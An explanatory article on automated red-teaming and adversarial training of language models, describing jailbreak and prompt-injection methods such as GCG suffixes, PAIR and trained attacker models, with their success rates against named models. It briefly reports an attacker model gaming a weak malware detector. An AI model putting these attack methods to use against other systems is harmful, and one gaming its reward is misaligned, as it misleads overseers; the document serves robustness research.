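# Automated red-teaming of language models and adversarial training: what they share, how they differ, and whether attacks found by one make models more robust

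## What are automated red-teaming and adversarial training?

Automated red-teaming uses a computer program, often itself a language model, to find inputs that make a language model misbehave. Adversarial training uses a program to find inputs on which a model currently fails, trains the model to handle them correctly, and then repeats the search on the updated model. Both methods search for bad inputs, but red-teaming produces a record of failures rather than a changed model. A developer can then use that record as training material.

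A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual order of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge quantity of internet text. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same task but uses a much smaller set of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scorer is a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use these later stages to curb harmful output, and many attacks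 try to get round that training.

### The terms, with a homework tutor

Suppose a developer builds a homework tutor on a language model and trains it to give hints but refuse to write out finished answers. The tutor is the *target*, the model under attack. If it is also being trained to resist attacks, it is the *defender*. The *attacker* is whatever produces inputs meant to make the target fail, such as a program that rewords a pupil's request in a thousand ways.

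The *judge* decides whether an output counts as a failure. It can be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as a function that takes the request and the reply and returns 1 or 0. They distinguish the judge from the criterion the developer cares about, which nobody can usually check directly. For example, a judge that searches the tutor's replies for the number 42 will report a failure even when 42 appears in a harmless hint.

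A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, a pupil jailbreaks the tutor by getting it to write a short play in which a teacher reads out the answers to exercise 5. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. For example, the owner of a web page about volcanoes might hide an instruction for AI readers to recommend a brand of pencil. If the pupil asks the tutor to summarize the page and the summary ends with an advertisement for the pencils, the injection has worked. This injection is *indirect* because the text was in material the model was reading, not in the pupil's request. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, and compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

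*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack produces the failure. If the attacker tries 100 exercises once each and the tutor gives away 30 answers, the rate is 30%. Suppose the attacker instead gets ten tries per exercise, and an exercise counts as a success if any try works. If each try succeeds independently with probability 0.3, the rate for the same tutor becomes 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so a rate is hard to interpret without its counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) studies how choices about attempts and aggregation change the conclusions within one benchmark.

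### Adversarial examples

The mathematics of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would switch the label. The changes were too small to see. In one set, the classifier labelled every altered picture "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples and found that many also fooled networks trained separately on different pictures.

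Random noise harms a classifier much less than adversarial changes do. In one experiment, a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after noise had made them hardly readable. It got none of the adversarial digits right, though a person could read those easily.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why tiny changes to an input can fool a network. A unit in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of *n* inputs changes by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average magnitude of the weights. In an image with many thousands of pixels, changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the sum. The same reasoning leads to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs very little computation.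 It calculates once, for every pixel, which direction increases the network's error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction.

They then trained the network on these examples, continually generating new ones against its current version. On handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%, so the benefit came from searching for the few changes that caused errors. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a more recent paper about the same phenomenon.

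### The min-max formula and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of allowed changes, which in the paper's experiments alter each pixel by at most ε. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that increases the loss most. The expectation 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over pictures drawn from the data, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that make the average as small as possible. If the average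 is close to zero, the network is almost perfectly robust to changes in S, but not necessarily to other changes, such as rotating the picture or altering pixels by slightly more than ε.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a real network, so training alternates between the two problems. Their experiments on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, used ε = 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Each training step begins with an attack, which starts from a random point within the allowed range around the picture. Seven times, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves each pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest edge. A pixel with a value of 100 in the original picture can therefore go no higher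 than 108. This procedure is projected gradient ascent, where "projection" means returning pixels to the allowed range. Most papers call the attack PGD, for projected gradient *descent*, which is equivalent when applied to the negative of the loss.

In the defence step that then follows, the program holds the altered picture fixed, keeps the original correct label, and changes θ a little to lower the loss on that picture. This step is ordinary training, except that the picture has been altered. The next time the program uses the same photograph, θ has changed, so it searches for a new δ.

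### What Danskin's theorem adds

That second half looks suspect because the worst δ may change when θ does, and the update doesn't account for this. The network might improve on one altered picture while its worst case stays the same or gets worse.

Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the worry does not apply. If exactly one δ attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the plain loss at that δ, with δ held fixed. A small enough step against this gradient therefore lowers the worst-case loss, so the step is in a descent direction for the whole problem.

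Neural networks meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. The theorem requires a smooth loss, but most networks contain units with kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. The theorem also requires the true maximum, and gradient ascent finds only a local one. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that another gradient method would not do much better. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that solving the inner problem badly can give a misleading update and that practitioners usually stop the search early.

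The condition that there is a single worst δ turned out to matter. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary, that if several δ tie for worst, any of them will do. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) proved this false with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher, who co-wrote that paper, gives a one-line version in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Suppose the loss is θδ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so they all tie for worst. If we choose δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and the update lowers θ to, say, −0.1. But then δ = −1 gives a loss of 0.1, so the worst-case loss has gone up. When several worst cases tie, an update has to take all of them into account. Near-ties also seem common in practice. Cevher shows that searches from different starting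 points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses, and the 2017 restarts had given similar results.

Adversarial training works better than its theory can explain, so the case for it is experimental. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that the training still gives good robustness, at least against the kind of change used in training. Latorre and colleagues built a corrected update, but found that the ordinary method still did better on networks with the usual components, which they say current theory cannot explain.

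The experiments themselves are instructive. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large CIFAR10 network in three ways and measured the share of 10,000 test pictures that it labelled correctly, with the attacker working directly on each trained network:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack (FGSM) | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
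| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

FGSM rarely fooled the FGSM-trained network, but the network got nothing right against PGD, which for this network is a *held-out attack* (one kept out of training and used only for testing). The paper attributes this to the network overfitting to the very restricted set of examples that the one-step attack produces. Training on PGD worked much better, even against a search with a different loss function, where accuracy was 46.8%. Still, more than half of the altered pictures fooled the network, and accuracy on unaltered ones dropped by eight points. For a language model, the counterpart of accuracy on unaltered pictures is *benign utility*, how well the model does ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking it.

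### Red-teaming by people

Vassilev and colleagues define red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. For language models, the first testers were mostly human. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, is the largest early account. The team recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to talk a chat assistant into saying something harmful. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the worse one, and at the end the worker rated the attempt from 0 to 4. The project collected 38,961 attacks.

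It was meant for training as well as testing. The workers' choices between replies were used to train a scoring model, which was then used to train assistants by RLHF. By that model's scores, the RLHF assistants became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the assistants had been trained to score well on the same model. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

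Human red-teaming was also uneven. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused one template over and over, which paid better than thinking up new attacks. In their own informal testing, the researchers found a class of attack, asking the assistant to play a malevolent character, that was missing from the dataset they released. People also disagreed about how successful the attacks were. When reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with the original workers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced each rating to a success (3 or 4) or a failure (anything lower).

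Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which comes to roughly $60,000 to $75,000 for the whole collection, before staff time. A large developer can afford that once, but repeating it for every new version of every model is much less attractive. Ganguli and colleagues call the manual approach "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale, and point to work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who had already used a language model instead of human testers.

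Training against a fast, capable attacker doesn't always make a model robust, although an automatic attacker seems well suited to adversarial training because it can produce hundreds of thousands of test cases against the current version of a model. The one-step attack on images was fast, needed little computation, and cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.2% to 32.7%, but the network trained on its output had no resistance to a better search. If an automatic attacker is good at finding a language model's failures, does training on those failures work well?

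## How do automated attackers search for failures?

Automated attackers of language models have to search among distinct pieces of text. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, as an attack on an image classifier can do with pixels. Researchers have searched by having a language model write huge numbers of test questions, by swapping tokens with help from the target's gradients, and by showing an attacker model the target's last reply and asking for a better attempt. These methods need different kinds of access to the target, and the number of queries they use differs by factors of thousands.

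### Language models that write test questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. The chatbot ran on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The attacker, another copy of Gopher, wrote questions for the chatbot to answer. A smaller model, the judge, estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. The procedure needs only the chatbot's answers, not its parameters or gradients. The researchers tried four ways of producing the questions.

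In *zero-shot generation*, the attacker gets a one-line heading for a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it writes the questions. The heading does not ask for provocative questions, and the judge rated only 2.3% of the questions generated as offensive. Still, 18,444 of the half a million questions (3.7%) drew an offensive reply, which counts as a failure.

*Few-shot generation* puts five of those questions into the list as examples, so that the attacker writes more like them. The program picks the examples at random but gives more weight to ones that worked. A question's chance of selection is proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the probability the judge gave that the reply to it was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1.

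*Supervised learning* changes the attacker's parameters instead of its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, making only one pass through the data to preserve some variety.

*Reinforcement learning* trains the fine-tuned attacker further, with a reward of −log(1 − r) for each question. The reward is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99, so a question that almost always causes offence gets a much higher reward than one that does so half the time. Output without a question mark gets a reward of −3.

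With only this reward, the attacker could do well by writing one successful question over and over. The researchers therefore added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here q(t) is the probability the attacker gave to the next token t before reinforcement learning, and p(t) is the probability it gives now. If a token's probability has risen from 1% to 50%, its term adds about 2 to the sum. Training minimises α times this penalty plus (1 − α) times the reinforcement-learning loss, so a smaller α lets the attacker's probabilities move further from their original values.

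The table gives the share of questions that drew an offensive reply, with one reply per question. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the questions share, and a higher score means more repetition. The last row covers questions that paid human testers wrote for an earlier dataset.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 |
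| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 |

The attacker with the weakest penalty succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". These questions asked the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, which often worked. This is called *mode collapse*, where the attacker repeats a few successful strategies with small changes. A developer who read a thousand of these questions would learn little beyond that one weakness. With α = 0.4, the attacker was about as successful and as varied as the human testers.

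The zero-shot questions succeeded least often but were useful for diagnosis. Grouping the 18,444 failures by wording showed that the chatbot tended to go along with questions that had a dubious premise. The researchers also listed the 100 phrases in its replies most closely tied to offence, and 37 of them never appeared in the human testers' dataset. One offensive joke appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text, so the developer could delete it before training the next model.

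The attacker didn't need to be large. A 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, given few-shot examples drawn almost entirely from the most successful questions, got offensive replies 13.4% of the time, and its questions had a Self-BLEU of only 33.7. However, 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, about the same share as for the human testers.

Some of the counted failures are probably mistakes by the classifier, which was right about 85% of the time on a labelled dataset. It flagged only 3.7% of replies, so even a modest rate of false alarms could account for many of the flagged replies. Perez and colleagues recommend treating a flawed classifier's output as a list of candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

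Switching to another kind of failure took little work. To look for leaked phone numbers, the researchers changed the heading to one about phone numbers and used a short pattern-matching program as the judge. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. The researchers also had the attacker hold conversations with the chatbot, with up to eight messages from each side. Offensive replies became more common as the conversations went on, and were more likely if the chatbot had already given one.

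### Searching token by token

Fluent questions are a small part of what a user could type. To search beyond them, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the user's harmful request unchanged and added a 20-token suffix that did not have to make sense. They chose the tokens with a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

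The search needs a number to reduce, as the image attacks did. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the target's reply opens by agreeing to the request. For the homework tutor, the request might be for the answers to exercise 5 and the desired opening "Sure, here are the answers to exercise 5". If x is the request, s the suffix and y* the desired opening, with H tokens, the loss is

$$L(s)=-\log p(y^{*}\mid x,s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p\big(y^{*}_i\mid x,s,y^{*}_{1},\dots,y^{*}_{i-1}\big)$$

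The loss is 6.9 if the tutor would open this way once in a thousand times, and 0.7 if it would do so half the time.

The loss covers only the opening because after a model writes a first sentence agreeing to a request, the most likely continuation is usually what was requested. Many different answers would count as a failure, so requiring one particular complete answer would be too strict. The opening also repeats the request, because a suffix could otherwise get the tutor to say "Sure" by telling it to forget the homework and tell a joke.

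To reduce the loss, the program could try every possible swap of one token in the suffix. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 20 positions, each step would take 600,000 trials. GCG uses gradients so that it needs fewer trials. The network first represents each token as a list of zeros as long as the vocabulary, with a single 1 marking that token. Users can only send whole tokens, but the network's arithmetic also works for mixtures, such as 0.9 of one token and 0.1 of another. The program can therefore calculate how quickly the loss would fall if a position began to shift towards any other token. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for all 600,000 swaps.

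These estimates are rough, because a real swap goes all the way to the new token and the gradient describes only the start of the move. GCG therefore uses them just to make a shortlist. Each step goes as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient and list the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 swaps.
2. Pick 512 of these at random and run the target on each one to get its true loss.
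3. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

The program repeats this 500 times, for 256,000 trials in all. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, is almost the same but picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. The results below show that this small difference matters.

To find a suffix that works for many requests, the program adds up the losses and gradients over a set of requests and looks for swaps that lower the total loss. It starts with one request and adds the next only after the suffix works on the earlier ones. Summing over several models as well makes the suffix less dependent on any one model's quirks.

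Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request. The suffix worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and on 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with more safety training. A suffix found with AutoPrompt worked on 98% for Vicuna and 35% for Llama-2. On Llama-2, the shared suffix also did better than separate searches for each request, which succeeded for only 56 of 100 requests.

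GCG needs gradients, so it can't run directly on a model whose parameters are secret. The researchers tested such models by *transfer*, optimising a suffix on open models and then sending it to the closed one. They optimised two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on that pair plus two Guanaco models, then tested all three on 388 new requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
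|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix was the other three joined together. For PaLM-2, the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, which makes its figures look higher than the others.

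Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it resembles the GPT models more than it resembles Claude. Zou and colleagues suspect this explains part of the difference between companies' models, and warn against concluding that newer models are simply more robust. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of the optimisation and then got worse, which suggests that the suffix was fitting details of the source models.

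All of these models date from 2023, and attacks seem to transfer much less well to more recent ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG for prompt injection. It optimised suffixes on the small open model Qwen3-4B and kept only cases where the attack could work on that model. A suffix shared across tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the drop may be due to a weaker attack, because these suffixes were optimised on one small model, while Zou and colleagues used up to four models.

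*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists many successors to GCG. Some speed up the search, and others imitate it using only the target model's answers.

### Refining a prompt by trial and error

A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot reads the refusal and tries something else, without calculating gradients. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) automated this process in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* with a method called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). "Black box" means that the attacker can see only the target's answers.

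The attacker is an ordinary language model with instructions that describe the goal and a general style of persuasion. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation. The attacker then explains what to improve and writes another prompt. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so the target has no record of earlier attempts.

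The researchers ran 30 of these conversations for each request, with at most three attempts in each, so PAIR never used more than 90 queries per request. Many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones, which suggests that much of the benefit came from trying different opening ideas.

PAIR jailbroke Vicuna-13B on 88% of 100 requests, GPT-4 on 48%, Llama-2 on 4% and Claude 2 on none. Its successful attacks averaged 10 to 56 queries, depending on the target. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and jailbroke Vicuna on 56% of requests and Llama-2 on 2%. GCG's 2% on Llama-2 is far below what Zou and colleagues reported for the same model, but the two papers used different requests and judges.

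PAIR's average query counts leave out the requests on which it failed. Against Llama-2, the four successes took an average of 56 queries each, but the 96 failures took 90 each, for a total of about 2,200 queries per jailbreak. The same calculation for Vicuna gives about 22. PAIR needs very few queries per jailbreak against a weak target and many more against a strong one, though still far fewer than GCG.

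Later attackers extend the same loop. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which writes several revisions of each prompt and discards those that are off topic. PAIR is a special case of TAP that writes one revision and discards nothing. *GPT-Red* (2026) gives its attacker the defender as a tool, so the attacker can test drafts before committing to one.

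Other attackers hold a conversation in which the target remembers earlier turns. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) had four reasoning models (models that write out their thinking before answering) attack nine targets over ten turns, and the four differed greatly. Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for detail once a target had started to give way. Qwen3 235B mostly failed because it often explained its strategy in its messages to the target, which then refused.

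An attacker in a long conversation also has to detect when it has succeeded. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, point out that attackers with a fixed plan waste turns because they ignore the target's replies, while attackers that read the replies usually need a judge to check every turn, which is expensive and inflates their results. They trained an attacker to decide for itself when to stop.

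### Attacks on new goals

All of these methods need a way to recognise a failure. Perez and colleagues had a classifier for offensive text, and Zou and colleagues wrote the desired openings in advance. Casper, Lin and colleagues argue in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) that this dependence limits the value of red-teaming. A developer with a good automatic test for bad output could use it to filter the training data or the model's replies, so the hard cases are those that have no test yet.

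*Explore, Establish, Exploit* searched for prompts that made a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods. It first collected 20,000 of the model's own statements, had paid workers label each as true, false or neither by common knowledge, and trained a classifier on the labels. It then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against that classifier. The attacker learned to write about American politics, and the model's replies touched on common subjects of misinformation. When the classifier was instead trained on an existing set of true and false claims, the attacker learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier marked as false. The existing set had no "neither" label, so the classifier had no good way to handle text that made no claim.

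Labelling 20,000 statements for every new concern is slow. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) describes how to train an attacker that takes its goal as a sentence in plain English. For each goal, a large language model writes specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and five yes-or-no questions for checking whether a reply achieves the goal. Combining the goals, examples and disguises gave 36,220 training prompts.

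The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small open model with ordinary safety training. It read one of these prompts and wrote an attack, the target replied, and a judge model answered the five questions. In the best setting, a successful attack earned 1, a failed attack 0, and output that the program couldn't read −0.2. Most of the training goals concerned offensive text, such as insults and threats. The researchers held out other goals for testing, including malware and code that imports nonexistent software packages. They scored attacks on the test goals with garak, an open-source testing tool whose detectors mostly use simple pattern matching.

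Training raised the attacker's success rate by about 51 points on the training goals (from 33.89% to 85%) and by about 8 points on the unseen goals (from 20.87% to 29.35%). The two sets of goals also had different judges, which may explain part of the difference. Another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on the unseen goals, but a developer following the paper's selection procedure would not have picked it, because it did not do best on the validation set.

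It is uncertain how well this generalises. Success on some unseen goals peaked before the end of training, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting to the training goals. On others, the trained and untrained attackers both scored zero because the generated prompts had changed the goal into something the detector didn't check for. All the results also come from single runs.

The judge also affected what the attackers learned. In early experiments, the researchers trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a garak detector supplying the reward. The detector for malware checks only whether the reply contains code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, which earned the reward whether or not the script could do any harm. They saw little of this when they trained attackers on many goals with written questions. They have not yet tested whether training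 a defender on the attacks makes it more robust.

### Access, cost and readability

| Attacker | Access to the target | Main cost | Attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, zero-shot | Answers | One query per question | Fluent |
| Perez and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Answers | Training the attacker, then one query per question | Fluent but repetitive |
| GCG | Parameters, or a similar open model | About 256,000 trials per request | Mostly unreadable |
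| PAIR | Answers | Up to 90 queries per request | Fluent |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Answers | About 240 GPU-hours for each pass through the training data, then one query per attack | Fluent |

Limited access constrains developers less than outsiders, because developers can run GCG on their own models. Outsiders have to rely on attacks that transfer from other models or that need only the target model's answers.

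Query counts are a crude measure of computation, since one query to a large model can take more than many to a small one. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted arithmetic operations instead, including those of the attacker and the judge. They stopped each attack after ten steps and counted a request as broken if any step succeeded. To break half of a set of 200 requests on Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed an average of 400 trillion operations per request, PAIR needed 39 trillion, and a simple attack that picks ready-made disguises at random needed 23 trillion. The simplest attack therefore used the least computation, at least for breaking half the requests. GCG normally runs for 500 steps, so these results give little evidence of what it can do with a large budget.

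The computation an attack needs also depends on the target model. GCG needed 20 times as much against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion, while the ready-made disguises needed only 2.8 times as much. GCG's increase is partly due to each trial taking more computation on a larger model.

An attack's success on one model can also be a poor guide to which attack will work best after more training. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. PAIR's success rate within ten steps fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks would have concluded that the training made the model safer if the attack was PAIR, or less safe if it was GCG.

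Training an attacker uses many queries at the start but saves queries later. *PISmith* (2026), which trains an attacker for prompt injection, used 15,000 queries to the target during training and then 10 for each test case. PAIR needed no training but averaged 43.8 queries per case. The trained attacker therefore uses fewer queries in total after about 440 cases, and over the paper's 1,700 cases it used fewer than half as many as PAIR. This assumes the target stays the same, and *AutoPI* (2026) notes that a trained attacker may need more training when the target becomes more robust. In *AutoPI*'s comparison of prompt-injection attackers, training took from zero to about 78 GPU-hours, and each attempt took between 0.6 and 14 GPU-seconds.

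Readable attacks are more useful for working out what is wrong with a model. A developer can recognise the weakness behind the question about invisibility and write other questions that test for it. Most GCG suffixes are too obscure for this, although Zou and colleagues found fragments that made some sense, including a rough instruction for how to begin the reply. Readable attacks may also transfer better to other models. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR's prompts from Vicuna worked on GPT-4 for 27% of requests, compared with 4% for GCG's. On GPT-3.5, though, GCG's prompts did slightly better, at 57% compared with 52%.

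Zou and colleagues end by asking whether developers could train models to resist their attack by running it repeatedly and teaching the model the right response each time. The amount of computation is an obstacle. Mądry and colleagues calculated seven gradients to attack each picture during training, while the standard GCG search calculates 500 gradients and runs 256,000 trials for one request. The developer would also need new suffixes as the model's parameters changed.

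## In what sense are they the same procedure?

Automated red-teaming is the inner step of adversarial training, the search for attacks on a fixed model. A developer who then trains the model on the results adds the outer step. The two steps amount to adversarial training only if the search is good and the developer repeats it as the model changes. For example, a developer who ran GCG repeatedly on a model, and taught it the right response each time, would be doing adversarial training with a search over tokens instead of pixels.

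### Common notation

Let *x* be whatever the attacker starts from, such as a picture or a harmful request, and let *S(x)* be the set of inputs the attacker may make from it. The defender has parameters θ. It receives an input *a* from this set and gives an answer *y*, and the judge *r* scores the answer between 0 and 1, with 1 for a clear failure. The failure score of an input is the judge's average score over the answers the defender might give:

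$$F(\theta,a)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid a)}\big[r(a,y)\big]$$

If the judge returns only 0 or 1, F is the probability that the input produces a failure. Red-teaming a finished model with parameters θ₀ means looking for

$$\max_{a\in S(x)} F(\theta_0,a)$$

for many different *x*, with θ₀ fixed. Adversarial training also changes the parameters:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a\in S(x)}F(\theta,a)\Big]$$

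This is the min-max formula for image classifiers with a more general failure score. The attacks described so far differ in what they put into it:

| Attack | Starting point *x* | Allowed inputs *S(x)* | What the search raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | A picture | The picture with each pixel changed by at most ε | The loss on the correct label |
| Zou and colleagues | A harmful request | The request followed by any 20 tokens | The probability of an agreeing opening |
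| Perez and colleagues | None | Any question | The probability that the reply is offensive |

In some recent work, one program does both red-teaming and adversarial training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system with two training modes. In attacker-only mode, the defender stays frozen, and the researchers present this both as red-teaming in its own right and as preparation for the other mode. In co-training mode, the attacker and defender take turns learning. If the defender's reply to a harmful request gives the attacker a harm score of 0.8, the defender's reward for that reply is 0.2.

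The formula fits text less neatly than pictures because a picture's *S(x)* has an exact boundary, while there is no such measure of how far a rewritten request has moved from the original. An attacker free to write anything could turn a harmful request into a harmless one and get credit when the defender answers it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a judge to check that each rewritten request keeps its original meaning, and a rewrite that fails the check never ranks above one that passes.

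The defender's objective also needs an extra term, because a language model that refuses everything has a failure score of zero on harmful requests but is useless. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, since giving every picture the same label results in a high loss. Bullwinkel and colleagues mix harmless requests into the defender's training and reward helpful answers to them.

Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender should not have exactly opposite goals. If the attacker gained whatever the defender lost, it could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The min-max formula simplifies this arrangement by using a single score for both sides.

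### Separate searches and trained attackers

Projected gradient ascent solves the inner problem separately for each picture, and GCG can do the same for each request. Neither keeps anything from one search to the next. The reinforcement-learning attacker of Perez and colleagues instead has parameters of its own, φ, which training adjusts so that it can write new attacks without any further search. If *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*) is the attack it writes for *x*, its training looks for

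$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[F(\theta_0,\,g_\phi(x))\big]$$

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly in *AdvPrompter*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to write a readable suffix for any harmful request. Training took about 16 hours on two GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter target, and each suffix then took one or two seconds. GCG needed about 20 minutes per suffix, so the trained attacker takes less total time after roughly 50 suffixes. For 2,000 attacks, GCG would need about four weeks and the trained attacker about 17 hours, including its training. Researchers call this amortised optimisation, because the computation used in one training run is spread over all the later attacks.

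A single GCG suffix shared across requests is a compromise between the two. It took 5.6 hours on average to find and could then be reused without further search, but it could not be tailored to each request.

The trained attacker is faster than a separate search but somewhat weaker. For any *x*, its attack can be no better than the best input in *S(x)*, which a perfect separate search would find. On the requests used for training, separate GCG searches succeeded 99.1% of the time against Vicuna-7B, compared with 56.7% for one attempt by the trained attacker. The trained attacker reached 93.3% when it had ten attempts per request and any success counted. The ten-attempt result is the more useful comparison for a developer, since the trained attacker makes ten attempts in well under a minute.

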